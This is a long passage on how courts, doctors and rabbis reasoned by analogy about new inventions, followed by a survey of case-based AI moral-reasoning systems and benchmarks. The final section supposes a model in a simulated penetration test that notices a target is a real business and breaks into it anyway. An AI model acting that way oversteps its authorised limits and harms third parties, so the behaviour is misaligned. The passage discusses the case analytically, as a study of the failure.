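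In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority said that phone location records do not fit neatly under either of two sets of precedents. The records resemble bank records because a company holds them, and satellite tracking because they reveal a person's movements. But the majority found them far more revealing than a list of dialled numbers, and reasoned that people do not really choose to share them, since a phone creates them whenever it is on. By five votes to four, the Court declined to extend its earlier rulings on bank records and dialled numbers, and held that the police had needed a warrant. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, considered this an ordinary request for a company's business records.

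Horty's reason model describes the first part of this decision well. The new case had features in the suspect's favour that the bank and telephone cases lacked, so those precedents did not bind the Court. But they didn't require it to rule for the suspect either. To do so, the majority relied on a purpose the Court had stated in a 2001 case about a heat-sensing camera, which was to preserve the degree of privacy from government that people had when the Amendment was adopted. Earlier police could not have followed everyone for years, so the majority thought police should not gain that power merely because phones keep records.

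The majority called its ruling narrow and declined to rule on real-time tracking, on lists of every phone that had connected to a particular mast, or on whether the police could obtain records for a very short period without a warrant. The ruling resembles the provisional first decision that suits an unfamiliar invention, although the Court set no date for a review.

Eight years after *Carpenter*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered phone location records again in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a 2019 bank robbery had asked Google for the location of every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. Google's records were more precise than those in *Carpenter*, locating a phone to within about 20 metres rather than to an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. They also contained an average of 720 location points a day,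 compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. The majority thought the resemblances between the cases "practically leap off the page" and ruled that obtaining the records was a search. When a dissenting justice complained that they had relied mainly on *Carpenter*, the majority readily agreed that they had.

*Carpenter*, which had fitted no precedent in 2018, became the paradigm for the next case, as Jonsen expected marginal cases sometimes would. The government tried to distinguish the new case on the grounds that the police had used only two hours of data and that Google's users had turned the service on themselves, whereas Carpenter's phone had recorded his movements automatically. Under the reason model, either difference could have allowed the Court not to follow *Carpenter*, so the majority had to explain why neither mattered. They answered that even brief tracking can reveal a visit to a doctor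 or a church, and that Google repeatedly urged people to turn the service on with a prompt that didn't say how often it would record their location.

The Supreme Court's ruling came late, however. Google received its first request of this kind in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it began storing the data on users' own devices and said it could no longer answer such requests. The Court ruled eleven months later and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in this case had been valid.

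### Training AI on books

In the same week of June 2025, two judges in the same Californian court considered another invention, the language model, and disagreed about what it resembled. Authors had sued the AI companies Anthropic and Meta for copying their books to train such models. American copyright law allows some copying as fair use, which judges assess by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

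In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the authors suing Anthropic compared training a model to training a person to read and write, and argued that they should be able to forbid it. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that people may have to pay for a book, but it would be unthinkable to charge them each time they remembered it or drew on it in their own writing.

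The authors then argued that computers should not be free to do what people do. They cited a ruling against a company that had used a competitor's material to train a search tool for court opinions. Alsup thought a "better analogue" would be an AI tool that wrote new legal text, and said that another court had found fair use in a case much like that. The case he cited, *White v. West Publishing* (2014), was about companies that copied lawyers' briefs into searchable databases. Those databases seem at least as similar to the search tool as to a program that writes.

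Alsup drew on education again when he considered the authors' fear that AI would flood the market with competing books. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* quotes his reply that they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". According to Fortune (2025), he held that copyright exists to encourage new works, not to protect authors from competition.

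Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He argued that one person using a language model can produce countless competing books in a fraction of the usual time, which a class of children who learn to write can't do. He thought this kind of harm to the market could often make training unlawful, but he ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had presented too little evidence that such harm was happening. The Copyright Alliance, which campaigns for rights holders, calls the comparison with schoolchildren absurd for similar reasons.

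The judges reached the same verdict, but their reasons could lead to opposite verdicts in a case with better evidence. One way to test the comparison between language models and schoolchildren is to imagine a school whose pupils could each write a thousand good novels a day. If established authors would have no complaint against that school, then scale doesn't matter and Alsup is right. If the law should protect them because otherwise nobody could afford to write, then the school is as much of a problem as the language model. The answer depends on what copyright is for, which comparisons to schoolchildren or pirates can't settle.

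Alsup could decide another part of the Anthropic case without an imaginative comparison. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, whether or not it used them for training. It argued that the library was part of the training, but Alsup judged the library as a separate use and ruled that the piracy was not fair use. He drew on a 1992 ruling about an oil company that photocopied scientific articles for its employees, and on the ordinary principle that people who want a book should pay for it.

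In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each book covered, to settle the claims over the pirated books, which had raised the familiar question. Because of the settlement, no appeal court would review the comparison with schoolchildren in that case. The first ruling had come only ten months after the authors sued, which is very quick compared with the history of the telephone. But a quick first ruling may not last, and *Olmstead*, which also came fairly early in the history of wiretapping, did not.

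### The ventilator and the meaning of death

Doctors once had little reason to ask which organ's failure meant a person had died, because if the whole brain stopped working, breathing stopped and the heart soon did too. In the 1950s hospitals began using mechanical ventilators, which could keep a patient's lungs and heart going after the brain had stopped. In 1959 the French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 such patients. They called the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma, but did not say the patients were dead.

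The law still used the old signs of death. In *Smith v. Smith* (1958), a husband died at once in a car crash, and his wife lay unconscious for 17 days before she died. Someone with an interest in the estate argued that the couple had died at the same time. The Supreme Court of Arkansas disagreed, because a person who is still breathing is not dead.

Doctors and theologians could also draw on their long discussion of when a doctor may stop treating a dying patient. An anaesthetist put the problem of ventilators to Pope Pius XII, who answered in 1957 that doctors have no duty to use extraordinary means to prolong life. He added that it was for doctors, not the Church, to say when death occurs. Under the rule on extraordinary means, a doctor could have switched off the ventilator without anyone redefining death.

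The old rules about stopping treatment did not permit doctors to remove a beating heart from a living patient. Surgeons performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967. The following August, a committee at Harvard Medical School under Henry Beecher published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, which proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The committee said a new criterion was needed because patients with no hope of recovery were a burden on their families and hospitals, and because the old criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs.

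The committee's tests checked that the patient did not respond, move or breathe unaided, and had no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would support the diagnosis. Doctors had to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs as causes and repeat the tests after at least 24 hours. The committee said doctors should declare death before switching off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be switching it off on someone the law might still consider alive.

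Kansas adopted a law recognising death by brain criteria in 1970. In 1981 a presidential commission recommended the Uniform Determination of Death Act as a model for every state. Under the Act, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped. This model law came 13 years after the Harvard report and roughly 30 years after ventilators were first widely used.

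Besides settling who could donate organs, the new definition reclassified some patients from living to dead, which changed how existing rules on inheritance, insurance, burial and homicide applied to them. It also made old records of death ambiguous, much as egg donation did with records of motherhood. The heart and the brain had both stopped in the deaths that earlier doctors recorded, so those records could fit either definition.

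The commission argued that the brain coordinates the rest of the body, so that without it only a collection of organs remains. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged this with about 175 cases in which the body had survived for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death. In one, a boy's body had survived for more than 14 years. Ten years later the President's Council on Bioethics largely accepted that the old argument failed. Most of its members still wanted to count brain death as death, and argued instead that a living organism must be able to act on its surroundings to meet its own needs, for example by drawing breath.

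People who keep a verdict after its main supporting argument fails may have had good reasons that they had not yet put into words. They may also be reluctant to give up a practice that transplant surgery depends on, and the history is consistent with both explanations.

The view that brain death is death is less settled than it was. Doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead by brain criteria in 2013. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows a religious objection to those criteria, and her heart stopped in 2018. She has two death certificates, dated more than four years apart. Some patients diagnosed as brain-dead by the usual tests also still release hormones that the brain controls, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of "all functions of the entire brain" that the Uniform Determination of Death Act requires. The Uniform Law Commission began revising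 the Act in 2021 and paused the work in 2023 because its members could not agree.

Newer technology has raised doubts about the other part of the definition of death, the irreversible loss of circulation. In one method of obtaining organs, doctors wait until a patient's heart has stopped, declare death, and then use a pump to restart circulation while blocking blood flow to the brain. The American College of Physicians called for a pause in this practice in 2021. One of its objections was that the loss of circulation is not irreversible if doctors then restart it.

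### Electricity and the Sabbath

Jewish law forbids 39 categories of work on the Sabbath, including kindling a fire, building and writing. Rabbis extend these categories by comparing new acts with old ones. When electric light arrived in the late nineteenth century, they had to decide whether pressing a switch was work and, if so, which kind.

Jewish law had a good precedent for the incandescent light bulb, which shines because electricity heats a metal filament until it glows. The medieval authority Maimonides had classed heating metal until it glows as a form of kindling. Some early rulings compared electricity to fire in a different way. Rabbi Yechiel Michel Epstein permitted people to switch on electric lights on festivals, when Jewish law allows them to light one flame from another but not to create a new one. He seems to have thought of the current as fire already in the wires. Later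 authorities generally rejected this view, partly because they understood better how electricity works.

An electric bell or fan was harder to classify because nothing in it needs to glow. Michael Broyde and Howard Jachter's survey *The Use of Electricity on Shabbat and Yom Tov* (1991) collects the main proposals.

| Proposed category | The older act it resembles | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Kindling | Making a spark or heating metal until it glows | Many devices do neither, or do so only by accident |
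| Creating something new | Perfuming a garment | The old ban may cover only scent and a few similar things |
| Building | Joining parts into a working whole | People open and close a circuit all day, as they do a door |
| Completing an object | The final hammer blow that finishes a tool | The appliance was already finished when its owner bought it |
| None | No older act | Observant Jews had already come to treat it as forbidden |

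Rabbi Yitzchak Schmelkes proposed the comparison with perfume in the nineteenth century. Closing a circuit adds a current, just as perfuming a garment adds a scent that was not there before. Rabbi Avraham Karelitz, known as the Chazon Ish, preferred a comparison with building, because a switch makes a dead wire live and joins the parts of a device into something that works.

Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, who wrote a book on electricity in 1935, found none of these comparisons convincing. He argued that closing a circuit can't be building if people intend to open it again soon, just as closing a door isn't building a wall. He concluded that using a device without heat or light broke no Sabbath law in itself. He still didn't tell people to use such devices, because the custom of avoiding electricity was already established and he feared that people who heard that a fan was permitted would start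 switching on lights.

Orthodox authorities therefore reached a stable verdict for everyday purposes without agreeing on which past case applied. This resembles Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, except that here the authorities dispute even the narrow reason. The verdict did not depend on any one comparison, so refuting one did not overturn it. Caution also helped, because a community that takes the Sabbath seriously would see wrongly permitting a fan as a sin, while wrongly forbidding it would only leave people hot for an afternoon.

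The disagreement matters in unusual cases. Jewish law treats some prohibitions as biblical and others as rabbinic, and it relaxes the rabbinic ones more readily, for example for a person who is ill but not in danger. Closing a circuit is a biblical offence if it counts as building, and a rabbinic one if it resembles perfuming a garment. If it only breaks a custom, the rule can be relaxed more readily still. Auerbach permitted opening a refrigerator even though this may start its motor, whereas some others advised people to wait until the motor was already running. Modern LED lights have no glowing filament, so the best precedent no longer clearly applies to them.

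The verdict looks less stable if one includes other branches of Judaism. In 1950 a committee of the Conservative movement approved a ruling that allowed uses of electricity that add to the enjoyment of the Sabbath. In 2012 the movement approved an opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins holding that operating a circuit is not inherently forbidden but that recording data on a device resembles writing. A community can seem to agree about an invention partly because the people who disagree belong to a different community.

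### The limits of the historical record

These episodes are a poor sample of inventions, so nobody can use them to estimate how often an invention lacks a counterpart in past cases. They are famous because they produced long written judgments that people still read, and most of them come from the United States. The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, and it took the Causbys' because the question was important. Many inventions never reach a court, because an old rule easily covers them or because the people they harm can't afford a lawyer.

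Failures are especially hard to find. If the police used a new device for years and nobody they watched learned of it, there would be no judgment to study. If everyone accepted a false match between an invention and a past case, the decision would look like a routine application of an old rule. *Olmstead* is recognized as a mistake only because later judges reconsidered it, and there may be other mistakes that no one has reconsidered.

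Hindsight also makes the winning comparison look more obvious than it was. Today a telephone call seems so much like a sealed letter that Taft's reasons can sound like excuses, but four other justices had read Brandeis's argument and still agreed with Taft. Brandeis's own judgement about precedents was not always so good. In a less remembered part of the same dissent, he listed rulings that he thought had sensibly adapted the Constitution to modern conditions, including the previous year's *Buck v. Bell*, the sterilisation ruling that Sunstein criticises.

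How long each answer took also depends on when one starts and stops counting. The law on wiretapping took 39 years to change if one counts from the first ruling to its reversal, but six if one stops when Congress acted, and 91 if one starts with the invention of the telephone. Several things had usually changed together by the time an answer came. By 1967 there was a federal law on wiretapping, telephones were everywhere, and none of the justices who decided *Olmstead* was still on the Court. One can't rerun the period without Brandeis's comparison to see whether the law would have changed anyway.

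A fairer test would be to ask people to predict which comparison will prevail. In the dispute over training AI on books, someone could still record lawyers' predictions about whether courts in twenty years will see a language model as more like a schoolchild or a factory for competing books.

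## How AI systems that learn from cases handle unfamiliar situations

Judges have to name the precedents they rely on, so anyone who disagrees can check whether a precedent fits. AI systems that work from past cases vary in how far they allow this check. Some programs compare explicit descriptions of stored cases and can report that two cases have too little in common. Some language models receive a few past cases with each new question and can reject them all, though the system must then reach an answer another way. Most language models work without a list of cases. Their training examples changed the numbers that determine their answers, and no step in producing an answer checks whether any of those examples fits. For such a model, "no precedent fits" means only that its training included nothing relevantly like the present situation, and users usually can't check whether this is true.

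### Truth-Teller and the comparison of stored cases

Truth-Teller, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, but did not decide what anyone should do. In *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, McLaren and Ashley (1995) presented it as a step towards a computer model of casuistry.

In one example, a young lawyer called Victor must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, must decide whether to speak up after discovering halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit. The program started from a description of each case that listed the people, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. It matched the client's right to know about Victor's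 inexperience with the other teams' right to a game played by the rules, because both are matters of fairness. It then adjusted for context. Fairness counts for more in Victor's case because clients place great trust in their lawyers, but Terry has an extra reason to be honest, which is to set an example to the children. Finally, the program selected the points most worth making and wrote them out in English.

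Truth-Teller could also report that two cases were hard to compare, as it did with Victor's dilemma and Josh's. A wanted murderer had asked Josh for the address of his next likely victim, so only Josh's answer could lead to a death. The program also classed two cases as incomparable if they shared no similar reasons for the same action. These checks are better than always returning the nearest case, but every reason in the program belonged to one of four broad types: fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit and avoiding harm. With so few types, many pairs of dilemmas would have something in common. One ethicist questioned a match between improving one's professional status and making money, which the program had grouped as "producing benefit".

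Five ethicists graded 20 of the program's comparisons and two written by people, without knowing which were which. On a scale of 1 to 10, the program's comparisons averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context, while the human comparisons averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's comparisons scored higher than one of the human ones on all three measures. But two human texts are a very small sample, and they covered different pairs of cases from the program's. Several ethicists also noticed that the program's comparisons never covered how a case would change if some fact were different.

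The test did not show how the program would handle an invention. People had to describe each case in the program's vocabulary, which included about 80 kinds of relationship. Suppose a chatbot imitates a dead man, and his mother, who has dementia, asks it when he is coming to dinner. Someone would have to choose a category for the relationship between the mother and the chatbot. If they chose parent and child, the program might give more weight to her right to an honest answer than if they chose customer and seller. The program could not determine which category was right or detect that neither was.

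### Writing cases that nobody has brought yet

Language models can read a case in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate it into a fixed vocabulary. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to build a collection of decided cases for such models to follow. Each case pairs a question that somebody might ask an AI system with people's judgements of which kinds of reply would be appropriate.

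The team, mostly from the University of Washington, began with legal advice and collected 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed how an AI system should reply to these questions and identified the factors that the right kind of reply depended on. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each question by changing one factor at a time. In the last step, members of the public improve the questions and rate possible replies, which include a detailed answer, general advice, a refusal and a request for more information.

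In one question, a company that sells data from players of its popular mobile game and shows them advertisements asked what its legal strategy should be. The experts named five dimensions: where the company operates, whether advertisers also collect data, whether children play, what kind of data is involved, and how the terms of service are worded. The researchers asked GPT-4 for three variations on the second dimension. In the first, the advertisers collected no data; in the second, they collected data but kept it to themselves; and in the third, they shared it with the company. The experts' note on this dimension covered only whether advertisers collected data, so the distinction between sharing data and keeping it came from GPT-4.

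A language model can therefore divide a known dimension more finely, but this method does not lead it to a dimension that nobody has named. Suppose each of the five dimensions has three settings, giving 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 versions of the question. The company then adds artificial characters that befriend lonely players and ask them for presents that cost real money. None of the 243 versions mentions artificial friends, so the verdicts on them can't show whether artificial friends matter. Ten settings for each dimension would give 100,000 versions, all with the same omission. Someone has to suggest "whether the game befriends its players" as a dimension before GPT-4 can write variations on it, which it could do in seconds.

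A new dimension can still enter the proposed system in two ways. Members of the public can edit the text of a question freely, so anyone who had heard of such a game could add it. Feng and colleagues also expect some users to ask questions with no close precedent, and plan to add those questions to the collection. This would help with the second question about artificial friends, but the system would still have to answer the first without a close precedent. Caputo's objection to this kind of proposal, that stored cases do not determine how a model will extend them, applies most strongly to that first answer.

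### Past decisions against written rules

Two members of the same team then tested whether past decisions guide people and language models better than written rules do. The two tasks in *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) were to predict whether the moderators of a Reddit forum had kept or removed a comment, and to predict how toxic a group of people would find a social media post, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 95 human participants came from the forums or groups concerned, and GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks separately.

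With rules, the participants or the model read the forum's guidelines, or a list of signs of toxicity, and gave an answer. With cases, they looked at the 15 past decisions most similar to the new case and marked those that applied. The answer was the most common verdict among the marked cases. The table shows how much more accurate the answers were with cases than with rules, in percentage points.

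| Task and group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters who had seen abuse but not been its target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, raters who had been its target | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Comments on a coronavirus forum | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Comments on a video games forum | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Comments on a forum about personal conflicts | +3.3 | +10.6 |

The differences in the last row are not statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that this forum's moderators were so tolerant of doubtful comments that past cases had less ambiguity to clear up.

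People did better when the cases they had marked settled the answer than when they decided for themselves. After marking the cases, each participant also gave a personal verdict. In the first four groups, these personal verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those based on rules, which suggests that people were better at recognising a relevant precedent than at drawing a conclusion from it. On the forum about personal conflicts, however, the personal verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on rules.

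This is good evidence that precedent works in a settled community with many similar disputes. It doesn't show that the method works for unfamiliar disputes, because the researchers drew the new and old comments at random from the same collections. They also counted an answer as correct if it matched the moderators' or raters' decision, and for an invention there may be no such decision yet.

If a person or model marks none of the 15 cases as relevant, the procedure treats them all as tied and chooses the closest one. The system therefore adopts that case's verdict even though the person or model has rejected every precedent. This is tolerable on a games forum, where every comment needs an answer and mistakes do little harm. It would be a serious flaw in a hospital, but an easy one to fix, since the program could pass the question to a person whenever no case is marked.

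The instructions also made it too easy for GPT-4 to find a relevant case. Chen and Zhang define a precedent as requiring substantially similar circumstances, but they told GPT-4 that a past decision was relevant if the new comment had "some similarities" to the old one, which is true of nearly any two comments on the same forum. Suppose a program gave friendly, personal medical advice to hundreds of worried members of the coronavirus forum. The nearest past cases would probably be friendly comments that people wrote and the moderators kept. GPT-4 could reasonably mark those as similar, and it would make no difference to the result that a program wrote the new comments.

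### Delphi

Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, gave a short verdict on whatever a user typed in, without a list of cases to consult. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe how they trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, such as helping a friend spread fake news. Most of the people who made these judgements were educated white Americans.

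When the researchers tested Delphi on judgements they had held back from the same collection, its answers matched people's 92.8 per cent of the time. The figure for GPT-4, which had no training on the collection, was 79.5 per cent. Delphi also coped well when familiar elements were combined in new ways. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test this ability, it was 16.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3. Judging the camera drone required the same skill, because the drone combined flying overhead with looking over fences. But any subject missing from the 1.7 million judgements was also missing from the ones held back, so Delphi's score of 92.8 per cent is weak evidence of how well it would judge inventions.

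Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to Delphi's website easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and that the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also classed spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Jiang and colleagues discuss "performing genocide if it creates jobs" and say that the training judgements contained too few such trade-offs. Presumably people rarely discuss these questions because the answer is obvious. A casuist would start from a clear case like this, but it may never appear in the training data of a model that learns from situations people happen to describe.

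Delphi's verdicts on new technology were hard to interpret. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*, it called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". One could defend the distinction, since a cyborg is still partly human. But Delphi gave only the verdicts, so a user couldn't tell whether the distinction came from relevant judgements about bodies and machines or from the way people use the two words.

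Newer models can explain their answers at length, but Brophy (2025) warns in *Black Box Deployed* that a language model often constructs its explanation after reaching its answer, and that the explanation may not reflect how it got there. If a model cites a sealed letter as its reason for protecting a phone call, a reader can still judge whether the comparison is good, but can't conclude that it produced the verdict.

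Which situations were unfamiliar to Delphi also depended on who had supplied the judgements. Delphi classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. The researchers also tested it on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, and it disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2 per cent, so its answers may partly have described how the world treats poor people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that critics objected to presenting a summary of some people's opinions as a future source of moral judgement.

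The researchers tried two ways of correcting Delphi's mistakes. First, they collected questions that Delphi had got wrong on the website, paid people to judge them, and trained a new version, which disagreed with 0.7 per cent of the human rights statements, down from 1.3 per cent. This method works only after someone has asked the question and noticed the mistake. The second method combined Delphi's verdicts with ten written moral principles, such as a rule against killing. A program split a question like the one about genocide into parts, gathered verdicts on the parts from Delphi and the principles, and looked for the overall verdict that conflicted least with them. Here a principle made up for a missing case, as critics of pure casuistry would expect.

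### Testing newer models on unfamiliar dilemmas

Current models learn from so much text that it is hard to find a dilemma unlike anything in it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared answers to 12 published dilemmas with answers to 12 unpublished ones. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and members of the public answered the same five questions. They had to say what mattered morally in each situation, how much it mattered, why, what followed overall, and what else they would want to know. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one.

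No model did significantly worse than the public on any question about the published dilemmas, but three of the six did worse at identifying what mattered in the unpublished ones. The differences were modest. The study's estimates imply that people would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of what mattered to a member of the public's about 41 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean the lists were equally good. GPT-4o won about 58 per cent of such comparisons on the published dilemmas, but no longer differed significantly from the public on the unpublished ones.

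The models may have done worse on the unpublished dilemmas because these included irrelevant details, rather than because the models had memorised the published ones. Published dilemmas tend to leave out such details and use morally loaded words such as "steal", which the researchers removed from the new dilemmas. The researchers also compared the best human answer to each dilemma with each model's first answer. This favoured people in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse in the second, which used the unpublished dilemmas.

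Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on that study, has since argued that such tests make models look worse than they are. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used dilemmas from MoReBench, for which philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria that a good answer to each dilemma should meet. When GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discussed 100 of the dilemmas, they scored between 68 and 72 per cent. When they were instead asked to write the criteria, as the philosophers had, their lists covered between 84 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' criteria. In a wider comparison of 11 models, points that appeared only in the models' lists outnumbered those that appeared only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one.

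This is encouraging, because a committee facing an invention first needs to know what might matter. A model that listed forty considerations about the employer's mail scanner could well include the fact that no person reads the messages. But Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its ordinary answers scored only 54 per cent. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. It may also mean that any long list will cover most of the criteria. The committee would still have to decide which of the forty considerations means its old ruling does not apply.

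Models' verdicts also depend on things that should make no difference. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examined how models assign blame in personal conflicts described on Reddit. Small changes of wording had little effect, but telling the story from another point of view, or changing whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, systematically altered the results, mostly in borderline cases. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes a test that placed irrelevant material before dilemmas from three collections, including Delphi's. According to Zhu and Lazar, such material can shift models' judgements by more than 30 per cent even when the dilemma is fairly clear.

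The first case about an invention may well be borderline, so a committee that consults a model should ask the question in several ways and vary the order. If the verdict changes with the order, the model has no stable answer, and knowing this is more useful than getting a confident answer to a single version of the question.

Training can make models more consistent. *MoralReason* (2025) took 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, added worked reasoning in the style of different ethical theories, and trained models to reason in the same way. On scenarios not used in training, the score for agreement with utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, rose by 0.757, and the score for deontology, which judges acts by duties, rose by 0.450. A model can evidently learn a way of reasoning from some cases and use it on others. But the test measured how closely models followed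 a theory, and someone still has to decide which theory a model should apply to an invention when the theories disagree.

### Which tests exclude similar training material

In most of these tests, the models may already have seen the dilemmas or similar ones. *MoralReason* kept its test scenarios out of the extra training it gave the models, but the models had already learned from a large body of text that may have discussed similar dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar used dilemmas that were already public, so the newer models may have seen them. Only the unpublished dilemmas of Kilov and colleagues were certain to be new to the models, and even those were new stories about familiar kinds of situation. A model may have been trained on thousands of stories about broken promises before it is given an unpublished one. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports that the philosopher Joshua May and researchers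 from Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue more broadly, in a 2026 *Nature* paper, that current tests fall short of proving moral competence.

In a stricter test, researchers could train a model only on texts written before the invention of the telephone, describe a telephone to it, and ask whether the police should need permission to listen to calls. Those texts would mention sealed letters and eavesdroppers but not Taft's or Brandeis's opinions on wiretapping. If the model compared a call to a sealed letter and explained why the comparison holds, that would be strong evidence that it can find a counterpart on its own, because its training texts could not have contained the comparison. A poor answer would be hard to interpret, because there is much less old text than new and the model would therefore be weaker than current ones.

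### Why developers favour judgement over fixed rules

AI companies release models long before anyone can test them in every kind of situation. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar gives several reasons why companies can't rely on a list of rules instead. AI agents can now act for people across so many kinds of software that nobody could write a rule for every combination of circumstances. Any instructions will be incomplete and need interpretation. People can't review everything agents do without losing the benefit of having them, and a separate program that monitors the agents must also recognise what is wrong.

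Lazar suspects that developers also hope a stable character will guide a model in situations its training examples don't cover. We trust an honest friend in circumstances new to both of us because we expect them to stay honest.

Anthropic makes a similar argument in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of. But it generally prefers good values and judgement, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. It adds that narrow rules may teach a model something broader than intended. For example, a model that learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.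 Anthropic still keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, relies more on an order of authority. It sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict, and includes some rules that no user or developer can change. Models are also meant to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording, so the Model Spec too leaves room for judgement. Lazar considers OpenAI's approach more legalistic than Anthropic's. He describes asking both companies' systems to find people who had sought advice online about getting round unjust rules. OpenAI's Codex refused outright, while Claude explained its reluctance and helped once he had answered its concerns.

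Hart's example of the toy car in the park supports a strong case against relying only on rules, but a model's judgement may also be poor in such situations. The model acquired that judgement from examples, so Caputo's objection applies here too. A model that good reasons can persuade, as in Lazar's story, may also give way to bad ones. Lazar distinguishes between recognising moral reasons and acting on them, and admits that his research has mostly been about recognition.

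### A real system mistaken for a simulation

The difference between recognising reasons and acting on them could matter a great deal in a security test. Suppose a company asks a model to break into a simulated network and tells it that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, but someone has mistakenly connected the model to the internet. The model finds signs that one of the systems belongs to a real business and breaks in anyway.

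A simulated break-in harms nobody, but it can look almost identical to a real one on a screen. The model may have treated the situation as another exercise, despite signs that it was not. Or it may have detected those signs but given them too little weight against finishing the task, in which case being better at judging which cases are alike would not have been enough.

A rule against attacking real systems would not necessarily prevent the break-in either, because the model has to accept that a system is real before it can apply the rule. A cruder rule might work better, one that requires the model to stop and ask whenever it finds evidence that its surroundings don't match the description in its instructions. The model could follow this rule without first working out whether the evidence or the instructions were right.
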